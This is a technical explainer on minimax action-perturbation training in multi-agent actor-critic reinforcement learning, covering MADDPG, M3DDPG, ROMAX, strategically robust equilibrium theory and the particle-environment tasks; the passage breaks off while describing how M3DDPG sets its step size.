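# Minimax action-perturbation training in multi-agent actor-critic learning: M3DDPG, ROMAX and their successors

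## Why do agents trained together fail when the others change?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts) learns from rewards which actions work well. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in one environment, so each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Agents trained this way often perform well with the partners they trained with but badly with any others. M3DDPG, an algorithm from 2019, and ROMAX, from 2021, are among the methods that try to fix this by training every agent against small, harmful changes to the other agents' actions. Both modify MADDPG, a multi-agent algorithm from 2017, and the weakness is easiest to see in MADDPG's update rules.

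### Markov games, policies and returns

The usual model for such a setting is the Markov game. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017), which introduced MADDPG, defines it for N agents as a set of states and, for each agent, a set of possible actions, a set of possible observations and a reward function. A transition function gives the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects the next state. In a chase where three slow predators hunt one fast prey, for example, the state is the positions and velocities of all four, an action is a push in some direction, and a collision gives the predators a positive reward and the prey a negative one.

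Because each agent has its own reward function, the same definition covers both teammates, who share a goal, and opponents. "Other agents" means all teammates and opponents of the agent in training.

A policy is a rule that turns an agent's observation into an action; "push towards the prey" is a crude one. The return is the total reward an agent collects, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_i=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_i^t$$

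Here $r_i^t$ is agent i's reward at step t, T is the last step, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Lowe and colleagues use γ = 0.95, so a catch worth 10 points counts for about 3.6 if it is 20 steps away. Each agent tries to maximize its expected return.

### Actors and critics

Actor-critic methods split the learning between two neural networks. The actor is the policy. In the chase, a predator's actor takes in what that predator observes and outputs a push. The critic takes in a situation and an action and outputs Q, an estimate of the return that will follow. If Q is higher for a push to the left than for a push to the right, training shifts the actor's weights so that it pushes further left in that situation.

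Learning from past experience works well when only one agent is learning. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, does this for continuous actions with an actor that always gives the same action for the same observation. When several agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing. For example, cutting left may help a predator only while its teammate covers the right, but the teammate is also learning and may stop doing so. Old experience then becomes misleading because the same action in the same state can now lead to a different outcome.

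Noise is also a problem. Lowe and colleagues give an example in which $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip and earn a reward only if all choose 1. A single trial then provides a learning signal with probability $0.5^N$, which is less than one in a thousand for ten agents.

### MADDPG step by step

MADDPG addresses this by giving each agent's critic information that its actor will never have. Agent i's critic, $Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)$, takes the actions of all N agents and joint state information x. In the simplest case, x is all the agents' observations concatenated. This centralized critic is used only during training. Because each agent has its own critic, opponents with conflicting rewards can train in the same run.

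Training alternates between play and updates. During play, each agent takes the action $a_i=\mu_i(o_i)$ plus random noise for exploration, where $\mu_i$ is its actor and $o_i$ its own observation. The algorithm stores every step in a replay buffer as a record (x, a, r, x′) of the situation, all agents' actions and rewards, and the next situation. The buffer holds a million records in Lowe and colleagues' experiments. After every 100 new records, the algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer and updates the agents one by one.

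The critic comes first. For each record the algorithm computes a target $y_i$ and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error:

$$L_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)-y_i\big)^2\right]$$

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i'(x',a_1',\dots,a_N'),\qquad a_j'=\mu_j'(o_j')$$

The target is the reward agent i actually received plus the discounted value of the next situation. To get that value, the algorithm needs an action for every agent in the next situation, and it computes these from the actors. The primes on Q and μ mark target networks, copies whose weights trail behind the originals and close one percent of the gap at each update. Without this lag, the critic would be chasing a target that jumps whenever the critic itself changes. (Lowe and colleagues print the target actions with the current observation $o_j$, but an action for the next step has to come from the next observation, $o_j'$.)

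Then comes the actor. Over a batch of S records, with k numbering the records and $\theta_i$ standing for the actor's weights, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k}\frac{\partial\mu_i(o_i^k)}{\partial\theta_i}\;\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial a_i}\big(x^k,\mu_i(o_i^k),a_{-i}^k\big)$$

The factor on the right is the direction in which agent i should move its action to raise Q, and the factor on the left converts that direction into a change of weights. Agent i's current actor computes its action, but the other agents' actions, $a_{-i}^k$, are the ones they took when the record was made. M3DDPG changes both formulas where the other agents' actions enter.

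When training ends the critics have no further use. Each agent runs on its actor alone, from its own observations.

Computing the target $y_i$ requires the other agents' policies, which are available in a simulation where one program trains every agent. Lowe and colleagues also let each agent learn approximations of the others' policies, and in one communication task these gave the same success rate as the true policies. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) attributes the requirement to MADDPG's particular critic rather than to centralized critics in general. COMA also uses a centralized critic but does not have this requirement.

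In that task, a speaker must tell a listener which of three landmarks to visit. The MADDPG listener reached the right one in 84% of episodes, compared with 32% for DDPG agents that each learned alone. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that few researchers still use MADDPG, since newer methods such as MAPPO often do better. The centralized critic, however, is now widely used.

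### A steadier critic and an actor fitted to its partners

A critic that takes in every action steadies learning for a simple reason. If the inputs include what everyone did, the probability of the next state no longer depends on which policies produced those actions:

$$P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)=P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$$

A record from early in training therefore remains a correct sample of how the environment responds, even after every policy has changed. A teammate's choice is also no longer unexplained noise to the critic.

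The environment's response stays fixed, though the value of a situation does not. The target $y_i$ fills in the next actions from the current partners' target actors, so Q estimates the return from continuing with *these partners*. The actor update has a similar bias because it evaluates Q at actions from the replay buffer, all of which come from a single training run. The buffer's million records make 40,000 episodes of 25 steps, enough to include clumsy early versions of the partners as well as exploration noise. But neither formula measures how agent i would fare if the others did something that none of them ever did in training, and for such actions the critic's output is extrapolation. At test time the actor runs without the critic and relies only on the reactions that worked in training.

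Lowe and colleagues warned that in competitive games, an agent can look strong because it has overfitted to its competitors. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), who proposed M3DDPG in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, likewise begin by observing that a centralized critic stabilizes training but still leaves policies brittle.

The clearest measurement of how MADDPG agents fail when their teammates change comes from *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained three agents on cooperative navigation, a task in which a team must cover three landmarks without colliding. In the run they report in detail, the agents covered all three landmarks in 48% of test episodes, and agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of those successes. The researchers then replaced two of the agents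 with scripted ones that always head for a fixed landmark, leaving one landmark free for the remaining learner. Agent 3 completed the task 78% of the time when landmark 3 was free, but only 2% of the time when landmark 2 was free. The scripted partners were not inherently hard to work with, since 78% is well above the original 48%. Agent 3 had learned to favour landmark 3 rather than go to whichever landmark was free. All the training runs showed a similar pattern.

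Lowe and colleagues had already proposed a remedy: train several sub-policies per agent and draw one at random for each episode. When Matiisen and colleagues tried it, agents that had trained together succeeded more often, but they still did worse with unfamiliar partners. Shuffling the order of the agents in every episode worked better, because an agent could no longer assume that the partner in a given slot would go to a given place.

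How much reward agents lose when paired with players they didn't train with depends heavily on the task. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) repeated the same two-player training with different random seeds, then paired players from different runs, a test now known as cross-play. The learners were independent and did not use MADDPG's critic. In a laser-tag game, the average joint reward fell 34% on the easiest map, from 30.44 to 20.03, and 72% on the hardest, from 20.15 to 5.71. In an apple-gathering game, where the players hardly need each other, it fell 0.3%.

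By contrast, LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, found no drop in mean reward after swapping in a policy trained with a different algorithm. They had trained a mixed team of drones and observers, again as independent learners. The mean reward was 125 before the swap and 129 after, but the standard deviations were 142 and 154, so the result doesn't rule out a sizeable drop. They also replaced only one policy at a time.

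Training with varied partners seems to help. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) compares agents in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and finds that those trained with diverse partners do better with unfamiliar partners than those trained with one constant partner. The practical difficulty is getting that variety. M3DDPG computes it from the critic, so it doesn't need a population of extra partners.

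### The particle environments and four tasks

Most tests of M3DDPG and its relatives take place in the games that OpenAI released with MADDPG as the *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*. Agents are discs on a plane, and landmarks are fixed circles that serve as goals or obstacles. A mobile agent chooses how hard to push in each of four directions, and some agents can broadcast a short message. OpenAI has archived its code, and the Farama Foundation maintains the current version, *MPE*. According to its documentation, games last 25 steps by default and the competitive tasks are not always zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

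Li and colleagues use four of the tasks, each with a cooperating team and one opponent. The reward rules below come from OpenAI's code.

In covert communication, Alice must send Bob a message over a channel that Eve can also read. Alice and Bob share a random key that changes every episode and that Eve doesn't have. Eve's reward is the negative of her error in reconstructing the message, while Alice and Bob each receive Eve's error minus Bob's. None of the agents move, and Alice and Bob don't receive Eve's output.

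In keep-away, opposing agents compete for a landmark by pushing each other. Scores from different papers may come from different versions of the game. In Li and colleagues' version, two cooperating agents try to reach a single landmark and push the opponent off it, while the opponent tries to occupy it. OpenAI's released code has one agent, one opponent and two landmarks, and only the agent observes which landmark is the target. In that code, the agent's reward is the negative of its distance to the target, and the opponent's reward is the agent's distance to the target minus its own.

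Physical deception also depends on hidden information. Two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the target, and the opponent does not. The team's reward is the opponent's distance from the target minus the closest team member's distance from it. The opponent earns more the nearer it gets to the target. The team does best by splitting up to cover both landmarks, so that its movements don't reveal which one is the target.

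Predator-prey is the chase described earlier, with three slower predators, one faster prey and two large obstacles. When a predator collides with the prey, every predator gains 10 points and the prey loses 10. The prey also loses points for leaving the area, since it could otherwise outrun the predators.

In each of these games, papers and code call one side the "adversary", meaning an opposing player that has its own goal and reward and normally trains alongside everyone else. Eve gains nothing from confusing Bob, and the adversary in physical deception gains nothing from keeping the team off the target. An attacker, by contrast, alters actions or takes over an agent at test time to lower the tested agents' reward. Sources also differ on which side they call the adversary. In predator-prey, Lowe and colleagues and Li and colleagues use the name for the prey, while OpenAI's code uses it for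 the predators and calls the prey the "good" agent.

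## What exactly does the minimax objective ask for?

M3DDPG trains each agent as though everyone else were out to ruin its return. Li and colleagues define the quantity that agent i's actor should maximize as

$$J_i(\theta_i)=\min_{a_j^t,\;j\neq i}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_i\right],\qquad a_i^t=\mu_i(o_i^t)$$

Here $R_i$ is agent i's return, the discounted sum of its rewards. Agent i's actions come from its actor, and the other agents' actions at every step are those that minimize agent i's expected return. The objective is to find the actor weights $\theta_i$ that maximize this minimum. "Maximin" would therefore be the accurate name, since "minimax" fits problems stated in losses. Li and colleagues use "minimax" only because it is standard in the literature.

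### The worst case, one step at a time

Searching through every sequence of actions for a whole episode is hopeless, but a recursion avoids the need to. Take the current actions as given. Agent i collects its reward, the game moves to a new state s′, and from there the others again do their worst:

$$Q_i^{M}(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=r_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{a'_j,\;j\neq i}Q_i^{M}(s',a'_1,\dots,a'_N)\Big|_{a'_i=\mu_i(o'_i)}\right]$$

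The only new element, compared with MADDPG's critic, is the minimum inside the brackets.

The two formulas differ slightly if the environment is random. In $J_i$ the minimum is outside the expectation, so the others fix all their actions in advance, whereas in the recursion they choose after seeing s′. If a coin flip opens either a left or a right gate, an opponent that commits beforehand blocks the open gate half the time, while one that waits for the flip blocks it every time. The recursive value can therefore be lower than $J_i$ but never higher. The two values are equal when nothing after the start of the episode is random.

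A recursion like this defines a value only if exactly one function satisfies it. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves this uniqueness for a single agent whose own actions an adversary can shift within a fixed bound. The proof carries over almost unchanged to shifts in other agents' actions.

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the operation that takes any bounded guess at $Q_i^M$, puts it into the right-hand side and returns the result. Take two guesses, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, that nowhere differ by more than D. The rewards cancel when we subtract $\mathcal{T}Q_2$ from $\mathcal{T}Q_1$, which leaves γ times the average difference between two minima. Those minima can't differ by more than D either. If the actions a* minimize $Q_2$, then

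$$\min Q_1\;\le\;Q_1(a^*)\;\le\;Q_2(a^*)+D\;=\;\min Q_2+D$$

and the same holds with the two guesses swapped. So

$$\|\mathcal{T}Q_1-\mathcal{T}Q_2\|_\infty\;\le\;\gamma\,\|Q_1-Q_2\|_\infty$$

where the double bars mean the largest difference over all states and actions. An operation that shrinks differences in this way is called a contraction. With γ = 0.95 each round removes at least 5% of the remaining error, and after 90 rounds less than 1% is left. Any starting guess ends up at the same function, which is the worst-case value of agent i's policy.

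The contraction proof assumes bounded rewards, an exact minimum and a fixed actor. M3DDPG only approximates the minimum, and its actor changes during training. Its one-step perturbation breaks the inequality used in the proof, because two nearly equal value functions can have very different gradients and so produce quite different perturbed actions. The contraction shows that the objective is well defined, but it is no evidence that M3DDPG's training converges. Nie and colleagues also show that, for a single agent, improving the policy against this value never lowers its worst-case return, but that result has no obvious counterpart when several agents learn at once.

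### Any action, or only a nearby one?

The formulas so far put no limit on the others' actions, so the minimization replaces whatever the others have learned to do with the worst possible actions. Their learned policies, including those of teammates, therefore drop out of $Q_i^M$, which depends only on agent i's own actor and the rules of the game.

M3DDPG's training solves a narrower problem. It starts from actions that the others did take or would take, and moves them a short way in a harmful direction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained like this explores only "locally worst" situations. Sun, Kim and How (2021), in *ROMAX*, write the limit into the problem itself:

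$$\max_{\theta_i}\;\min_{\|a_{-i}-\mu_{-i}(o_{-i})\|\le\varepsilon}\;Q_i\big(x,\mu_i(o_i),a_{-i}\big)$$

The list $a_{-i}$ contains all the other agents' actions, and $\mu_{-i}(o_{-i})$ contains the actions their current actors would choose. The perturbation radius ε limits the distance between the two. If the double bars denote the Euclidean norm, ε limits the other agents' combined deviation, whereas if they denote the largest single component, ε limits each agent's deviation separately. Sun and colleagues also attribute a constrained objective to M3DDPG, although Li and colleagues' own formula has no constraint.

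The same limit can be applied in the recursion, and the contraction proof still holds because both minima are taken over the same set of actions. But the other agents' actors must now also stay fixed, because the set is centred on the actions they output.

When ε = 0, each of the other agents has only one permitted action, so the minimum has no effect and the critic's target is the same as MADDPG's. As ε grows, the minimum is taken over a larger set, so the worst-case value of a fixed policy falls or stays the same. Once ε is large enough to permit every action, the problem becomes the unrestricted one. An optimal policy for that problem is a security strategy, which maximizes the return an agent is guaranteed whatever the others do.

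Deterministic actors are at a disadvantage in that unrestricted problem. If all the other agents work together against agent i, they amount to a single opponent in a two-player zero-sum game. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) notes that discounted games of this kind, with finitely many states and actions, always have an equilibrium in *randomized* policies. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The first player averages 0 against any opponent by flipping the coin, but can guarantee only −1 by always showing the same side. M3DDPG's deterministic actors have the same limitation as a player who never randomizes.

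The unrestricted objective can also leave an agent with nothing to learn. In covert communication, Alice's reward is Eve's error minus Bob's. If Bob and Eve may output anything, then whatever Alice sends, her worst case is that Eve reconstructs the message perfectly and Bob gets it as wrong as possible. All of Alice's policies are then equally good under the objective, including sending the message unencrypted. With a small ε, Bob's and Eve's outputs stay close to what their actors compute from Alice's signal, so her choice of code matters again. Limiting ε therefore makes the objective easier to compute and, in games where agents depend on each other, also helps make it worth pursuing.

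### How much hostility does the worst case assume?

Even with a small radius, the inner minimization assumes unusually hostile behavior from the other agents, partly because they all deviate at once. Suppose changing one predator's push by ε can lower the prey's Q by about 1 point. With three predators, the assumed loss is about 3 points, though perhaps only one of them will behave unexpectedly at test time. The assumed loss grows with the number of agents, so a radius that suits a game of three may be far too large for a game of ten.

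The worst-case actions are also coordinated. A predator that drifts left does the prey little harm unless another predator closes the right side at the same moment. If each predator independently deviates this way 10% of the time, the two deviations coincide 1% of the time, but the minimax objective treats the coincidence as certain.

The worst case also gives the others more knowledge and more freedom to change than real partners usually have. A real partner from another training run usually has consistent habits, which agent i might notice and adjust to. In the worst case, the others choose again at every step, knowing the full state and agent i's action. M2TD3, a single-agent method, uses the milder assumption that the uncertain quantity keeps one value throughout. In physical deception, the opponent isn't supposed to know which landmark is the target. Minimizing over its actions removes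 that restriction, because the critic's input includes what the team knows. If the radius is unlimited, the opponent goes to the target and deception is pointless. An agent whose teammate is also hostile can then do no better than head straight to the target itself, which would reveal it to a real opponent.

The last assumption is that teammates are as hostile as opponents. A predator that expects its partners to get in the way has little reason to learn a manoeuvre that needs two predators. Li and colleagues write that ideally only competitors would need perturbing, but that smaller perturbations to teammates improved the policies further. Plausibly, these perturbations mainly add variety to the training data and are too small for their hostility to matter much.

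All of these assumptions lower the estimated value, so an agent trained on them will tend to be more cautious than its real circumstances require. But the local objective leaves out the failure that Matiisen and colleagues measured in cooperative navigation. A partner that heads for landmark 3 instead of landmark 2 pushes in a different direction, and unless ε is large, that action lies outside the set. The training can therefore be too pessimistic about small deviations and still offer no protection against a partner's unfamiliar convention.

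Training every agent this way at once is also odd, because predators 1 and 2 each prepare for the other to be hostile when neither is. What would it then mean for all the agents to have settled on good cautious policies?

### Strategically robust equilibrium

Game theory has an exact answer for one-shot games. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, keep that structure but have each player guard against small departures from the others' equilibrium play. A set of strategies $\bar p^1,\dots,\bar p^N$ is a strategically robust equilibrium if, for every player i,

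$$\bar p^i\in\arg\max_{p^i}\;\min_{\sigma\in\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\bar p^{-i})}\;\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim p^i,\;a_{-i}\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big]$$

Here $u_i$ is player i's payoff, and each strategy is a probability distribution over actions. The set $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\bar p^{-i})$ contains every joint distribution of the other players' actions within distance ε of the one they play in equilibrium. The distance is optimal transport, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

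Such equilibria exist under the conditions that guarantee a Nash equilibrium in mixed (randomized) strategies, namely that the action sets are finite, or that they are closed and bounded and the payoffs are continuous. The computational complexity of finding one is no higher than that of finding a Nash equilibrium. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium *without* randomization exists when each player's payoff is concave in its own action. A neural-network critic is not generally concave, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that such an equilibrium exists for M3DDPG's deterministic actors.

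The definition gives a Nash equilibrium at ε = 0 and security strategies when ε is large enough to admit every distribution. A traffic example illustrates the values in between. A car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, while a family at the kerb can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium the car keeps its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses, the payoff is −50 for the car and −100 for the family. Under the security strategies, the car stops and the family waits. Lanzetti and colleagues find that the car slowing down while the family waits is an equilibrium from ε = 0.03 and the only one between 0.11 and 0.65. Above this range, the only equilibrium is for the car to stop and the family to wait. If as few as 3% of families cross, slowing down gives the car a better average payoff than keeping its speed.

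In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, Nash and security strategies coincide, so ε changes nothing. The competitive particle environments are not always zero-sum, so the choice of ε matters there.

### A game at three values of ε

Lanzetti and colleagues' analysis of competing firms (the Cournot model) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Two firms each choose an output between 0 and 10. The profit per unit is 12 minus the total output, so firm 1 earns $a_1(12-a_1-a_2)$. It fears that firm 2 will produce up to ε more than expected, and therefore maximizes

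$$a_1(12-a_1-a_2-\varepsilon)$$

Firm 1's best choice is $a_1=(12-a_2-\varepsilon)/2$. Firm 2 reasons the same way, and solving the two equations gives each firm an output of $4-\varepsilon/3$, as long as the worst-case rival output stays below the cap of 10. If ε is 10, each firm must allow for a rival at full capacity, and its best output is 1.

| ε | Output of each firm | Profit if both do as expected | Lowest profit within ε | Profit if the other firm produces 10 |
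|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash) | 4 | 16 | 16 | −8 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 | −3 |
| 10 (security) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows how caution protects the firms. The third is more surprising, since moderately cautious firms earn more than Nash players when nothing goes wrong. Each firm cuts its output for fear of a glut, which raises the price its rival receives. At ε = 3 the two together produce exactly what a monopolist would. Past ε = 6, profits drop below the Nash level, and from ε = 9 the firms play their security strategies.

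Lanzetti and colleagues call this effect "coordination via robustification". They also find it with four firms in three markets, in a routing game and in two small games with yes-or-no choices. *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026) reports lower costs for every participant in a model of electric-vehicle charging. *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) identifies a class of multi-step games in which robustness does not reduce payoffs and can raise everyone's.

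Caution can also lower payoffs. Suppose two partners' efforts reinforce each other, and each earns $a_i(6+a_j-a_i)$. Without caution, both choose 6 and earn 36. If each guards against the other falling short by up to 3, both choose 3 and earn 18, even though neither ever falls short. The effect of caution depends on whether the cautious action is good or bad for the others. It benefits the rival when firms compete, but can hurt teammates who need each other's effort.

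If agents trained with a minimax objective in M3DDPG experiments score higher *with their own training partners*, the reason may be that caution moved the whole group to a better equilibrium. An experiment can only show robustness by testing the agents with different partners.

### Perturbed strategies and perturbed actions

Limiting another agent's action to within ε generally gives a different worst case from limiting its distribution of actions to within ε. The two matched in the example with the firms because each firm's profit is linear in the other's output. Suppose a teammate's push lies between −1 and 1 and its actor chooses −1. With a radius of 0.1 on the action, the worst case is a push between −1 and −0.9. The simplest transport distance between distributions multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves, so a limit of 0.1 on that distance also permits a complete reversal,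 from −1 to 1, in 5% of cases. If a reversal causes a crash that loses 100 points, the expected loss is 5 points, while a shift of 0.1 may cause no crash.

Every action within ε corresponds to a permitted distribution that puts all its probability on that action, so for the same ε the strategic version is at least as demanding when the others' equilibrium play is deterministic. Other versions of the distance give long moves more weight. If the weight grows with the square of the move's length, the same limit allows a reversal in only 0.25% of cases.

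The difference is clearest when actions are yes-or-no choices. In the free-rider game that Lanzetti and colleagues study, each of two players receives 1 if anybody contributes to a public good, and contributing reduces a player's own payoff by 0.4. There is no action between contributing and not contributing, so perturbing an action by less than a full switch has no effect. The probability of contributing can still change slightly. In the symmetric mixed Nash equilibrium, each player contributes with probability 0.6 and receives 0.60 on average. If each player allows for the other's probability being 0.2 lower than expected, both contribute with probability 0.8 and receive 0.64 on average.

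An agent trained with M3DDPG can withstand every change within ε to other agents' actions and still do badly with a partner that is nearly always reliable but occasionally does something completely different.

### From one-shot games to many steps

M3DDPG's agents act over many steps, a setting the theory has only recently covered. The closest match to perturbed actions is in an air traffic paper, *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* (Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026). Each aircraft plans its path as if the others' control inputs could deviate to bring the aircraft as close together as possible. If no deviation is allowed, the result is again a Nash equilibrium. The limit on deviation covers the whole path up to the moment in question, whereas ROMAX's radius applies separately at each step. The paper measures total deviation as the square root of the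 summed squares, so deviations of ε at each of 25 steps add up to 5ε, and a radius that looks small for one step can allow a large departure over an episode.

Qin and colleagues can solve the inner problem almost in closed form because their aircraft have linear dynamics and the danger depends only on distance, a structure that a learned critic lacks. In simulations with up to eight aircraft, the robust plans changed risky paths and barely altered safe ones.

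*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) replaces the hard limit on the other agents' deviations with a penalty, so they can deviate by any amount. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, this gives a unique equilibrium under standard conditions, and the equilibrium policies are deterministic.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, apply a similar price in Markov games with finitely many actions. In one version, the inner minimization has an exact solution. Agent i values an uncertain payoff u at

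$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\tau u}\big]$$

where the average runs over the others' current policies and τ sets the degree of caution. Suppose a partner cooperates 95% of the time, which is worth 1, and otherwise the payoff is 0. As τ approaches 0 the value is the plain average, 0.95. At τ = 5 it is about 0.58, and as τ grows without limit it falls to 0, the outright worst case.

The penalty behind this formula doesn't allow probability to move onto an action the others never take, and Lanzetti and colleagues reject the underlying distance measure for that reason. Gonzales and colleagues largely avoid the problem by modelling players as imperfectly rational, so that every action keeps some probability. In their coordination benchmarks, the resulting agents did about as well as Nash-based ones with their own training partners and substantially better in cross-play.

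## How does M3DDPG turn the objective into an algorithm?

The minimax objective contains an inner minimization, which searches for the other agents' actions that give the trained agent the lowest Q. Training would have to run this search for every record in every batch, once for the critic's target and once for the actor's gradient. Because the actions are continuous and Q is a neural network, the minimum can't be computed with a formula. Running many steps of gradient descent each time would approximate it, but Li and colleagues consider that too much computation. They take a single gradient step instead, and call the technique multi-agent adversarial learning (MAAL).

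### One step down the gradient

In the critic's target, agent i's target critic $Q_i'$ takes in the next situation x′ and the actions $a_j'=\mu_j'(o_j')$ that the target actors would choose there. Let $\delta_j$ be a change to agent j's action. (Li and colleagues write this change as ε, a letter that here means the largest change allowed.) The objective then calls for the target

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,\min_{\delta_j,\;j\neq i}Q_i'(x',a_1'+\delta_1,\dots,a_i',\dots,a_N'+\delta_N)$$

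MAAL replaces Q with a linear approximation around the unchanged actions:

$$Q_i'(x',a'+\delta)\;\approx\;Q_i'(x',a')+\sum_{j\neq i}g_j\cdot\delta_j,\qquad g_j=\nabla_{a_j'}Q_i'(x',a_1',\dots,a_N')$$

The gradient $g_j$ is the direction in which a change to agent j's action raises Q fastest, so the opposite direction lowers it fastest. A linear function has no lowest point, however, and the further the others move, the lower it gets. Something has to limit the move, and in MAAL it is a step size $\alpha_j$:

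$$\hat\delta_j=-\alpha_j\,g_j$$

This one-step perturbation also exactly solves a slightly different problem, in which the other agents minimize the linear approximation plus a penalty of $\|\delta_j\|^2/(2\alpha_j)$ for each agent that deviates. A smaller $\alpha_j$ means a larger penalty for the same deviation.

The method takes little compute because one backward pass through the critic gives the gradients for all the other agents. It is also crude, because each $g_j$ describes what happens when agent j moves alone, so the step can miss harm that arises only when two agents move together. Sun and colleagues point out that a single step gives only an upper bound on the true minimum, since it may not find the worst actions.

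Li and colleagues adapted the idea from adversarial training, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy developed for classifiers in 2014. In their method, one gradient step finds a small change to an image that makes the classifier do worse, and the classifier then trains on the changed image. M3DDPG instead changes the critic's input and leaves the actor's observation alone, so the actor gets no sign that another agent has deviated. The actor therefore can't learn to react to a deviation and can only learn to choose actions that still work well if one occurs.

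### The two modified updates

With the one-step perturbation in place of the minimum, the critic's target becomes

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i'(x',a_1'+\hat\delta_1',\dots,a_i',\dots,a_N'+\hat\delta_N')$$

$$a_j'=\mu_j'(o_j'),\qquad \hat\delta_j'=-\alpha_j\nabla_{a_j'}Q_i'(x',a_1',\dots,a_N')$$

and the actor's gradient becomes

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_k\frac{\partial\mu_i(o_i^k)}{\partial\theta_i}\;\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial a_i}\big(x^k,\mu_i(o_i^k),a_{-i}^k+\hat\delta_{-i}\big)$$

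Here $\hat\delta_{-i}$ lists the other agents' perturbations, which are

$$\hat\delta_j=-\alpha_j\nabla_{a_j}Q_i(x^k,a_1^k,\dots,a_i,\dots,a_N^k)$$

(The printed formula for the target's perturbations has x where it needs x′.) Setting every α to 0 gives back MADDPG's two updates.

The two perturbations start from different actions. The target shifts the actions chosen by the others' target actors, which are close to what their current policies would choose. The actor's update shifts the actions that the others took when the record entered the replay buffer, including their exploration noise. If a predator pushed left with strength 0.9 early in training and would now push right with strength 0.5, the stored action is 1.4 away from its current behavior, and a shift of 0.1 is small by comparison. The actor therefore doesn't train against the worst action near the others' current policies, although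 Sun and colleagues' version of the objective requires this.

Like MADDPG, M3DDPG trains each agent on the other agents' stored actions. *3DPG* (2022), which proposes an algorithm that uses the other agents' policies instead, finds that agents trained on stored actions account for random behavior that the others show only while exploring. Some of the variety in M3DDPG's training therefore comes from old actions and exploration noise, as in MADDPG.

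The actor's gradient also treats the perturbations as fixed numbers. They actually depend on the weights $\theta_i$, because the weights determine the agent's action, and the worst reply to a push left may differ from the worst reply to a push right. Li and colleagues justify leaving this dependence out by saying that it doesn't exist. By the envelope theorem, a standard result in optimization, the derivative of an exact and unique minimum can ignore how the minimizing actions change. With a one-step perturbation, ignoring that change is a further approximation.

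### The training loop

M3DDPG keeps MADDPG's training loop, which runs the agents, stores their experience and updates each agent on batches of it. To update agent i, the algorithm draws a batch and takes three steps.

1. For each record, compute everyone's next action with the target actors, shift all of them except agent i's to lower $Q_i'$, and compute the target $y_i$.
2. Adjust agent i's critic towards $y_i$ as in MADDPG, using the stored actions.
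3. Shift the other agents' stored actions to lower the current $Q_i$, and adjust agent i's actor along the gradient given above.

The printed algorithm updates the networks after every step of play. But Li and colleagues say they kept MADDPG's training configurations, and Lowe and colleagues updated MADDPG's networks only after every 100 new records.

The agents never take the shifted actions, so they never experience the reward or next situation those actions would lead to. The critic can't use them in step 2 either, because the stored reward belongs to the actions the agents took. The critic can only estimate a shifted action's value from similar actions in the buffer. Exploration noise supplies many of these when the shift is small, but there may be none when the shift is large.

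### Three ways to set the length of the step

Li and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing α. If α is too small, the linear approximation is accurate but the learned policy may be far from the one that optimizes the minimax objective. If α is too large, the approximation error can keep the agents from learning good policies at all. Li and colleagues also found that no single α suited the plain step $-\alpha_j g_j$, because the size of the gradient changes during training and a fixed α "can lead to very unstable learning behavior".

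Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies Q and its gradients by ten, so the plain step moves the other agents' actions ten times as far, even though the game is otherwise the same. The steps also get longer within a run as the critic's estimates grow.

Their first remedy, also from adversarial training, fixes the length of the step and takes only its direction from the gradient:

$$\hat\delta_j=-\alpha_j\,\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}$$

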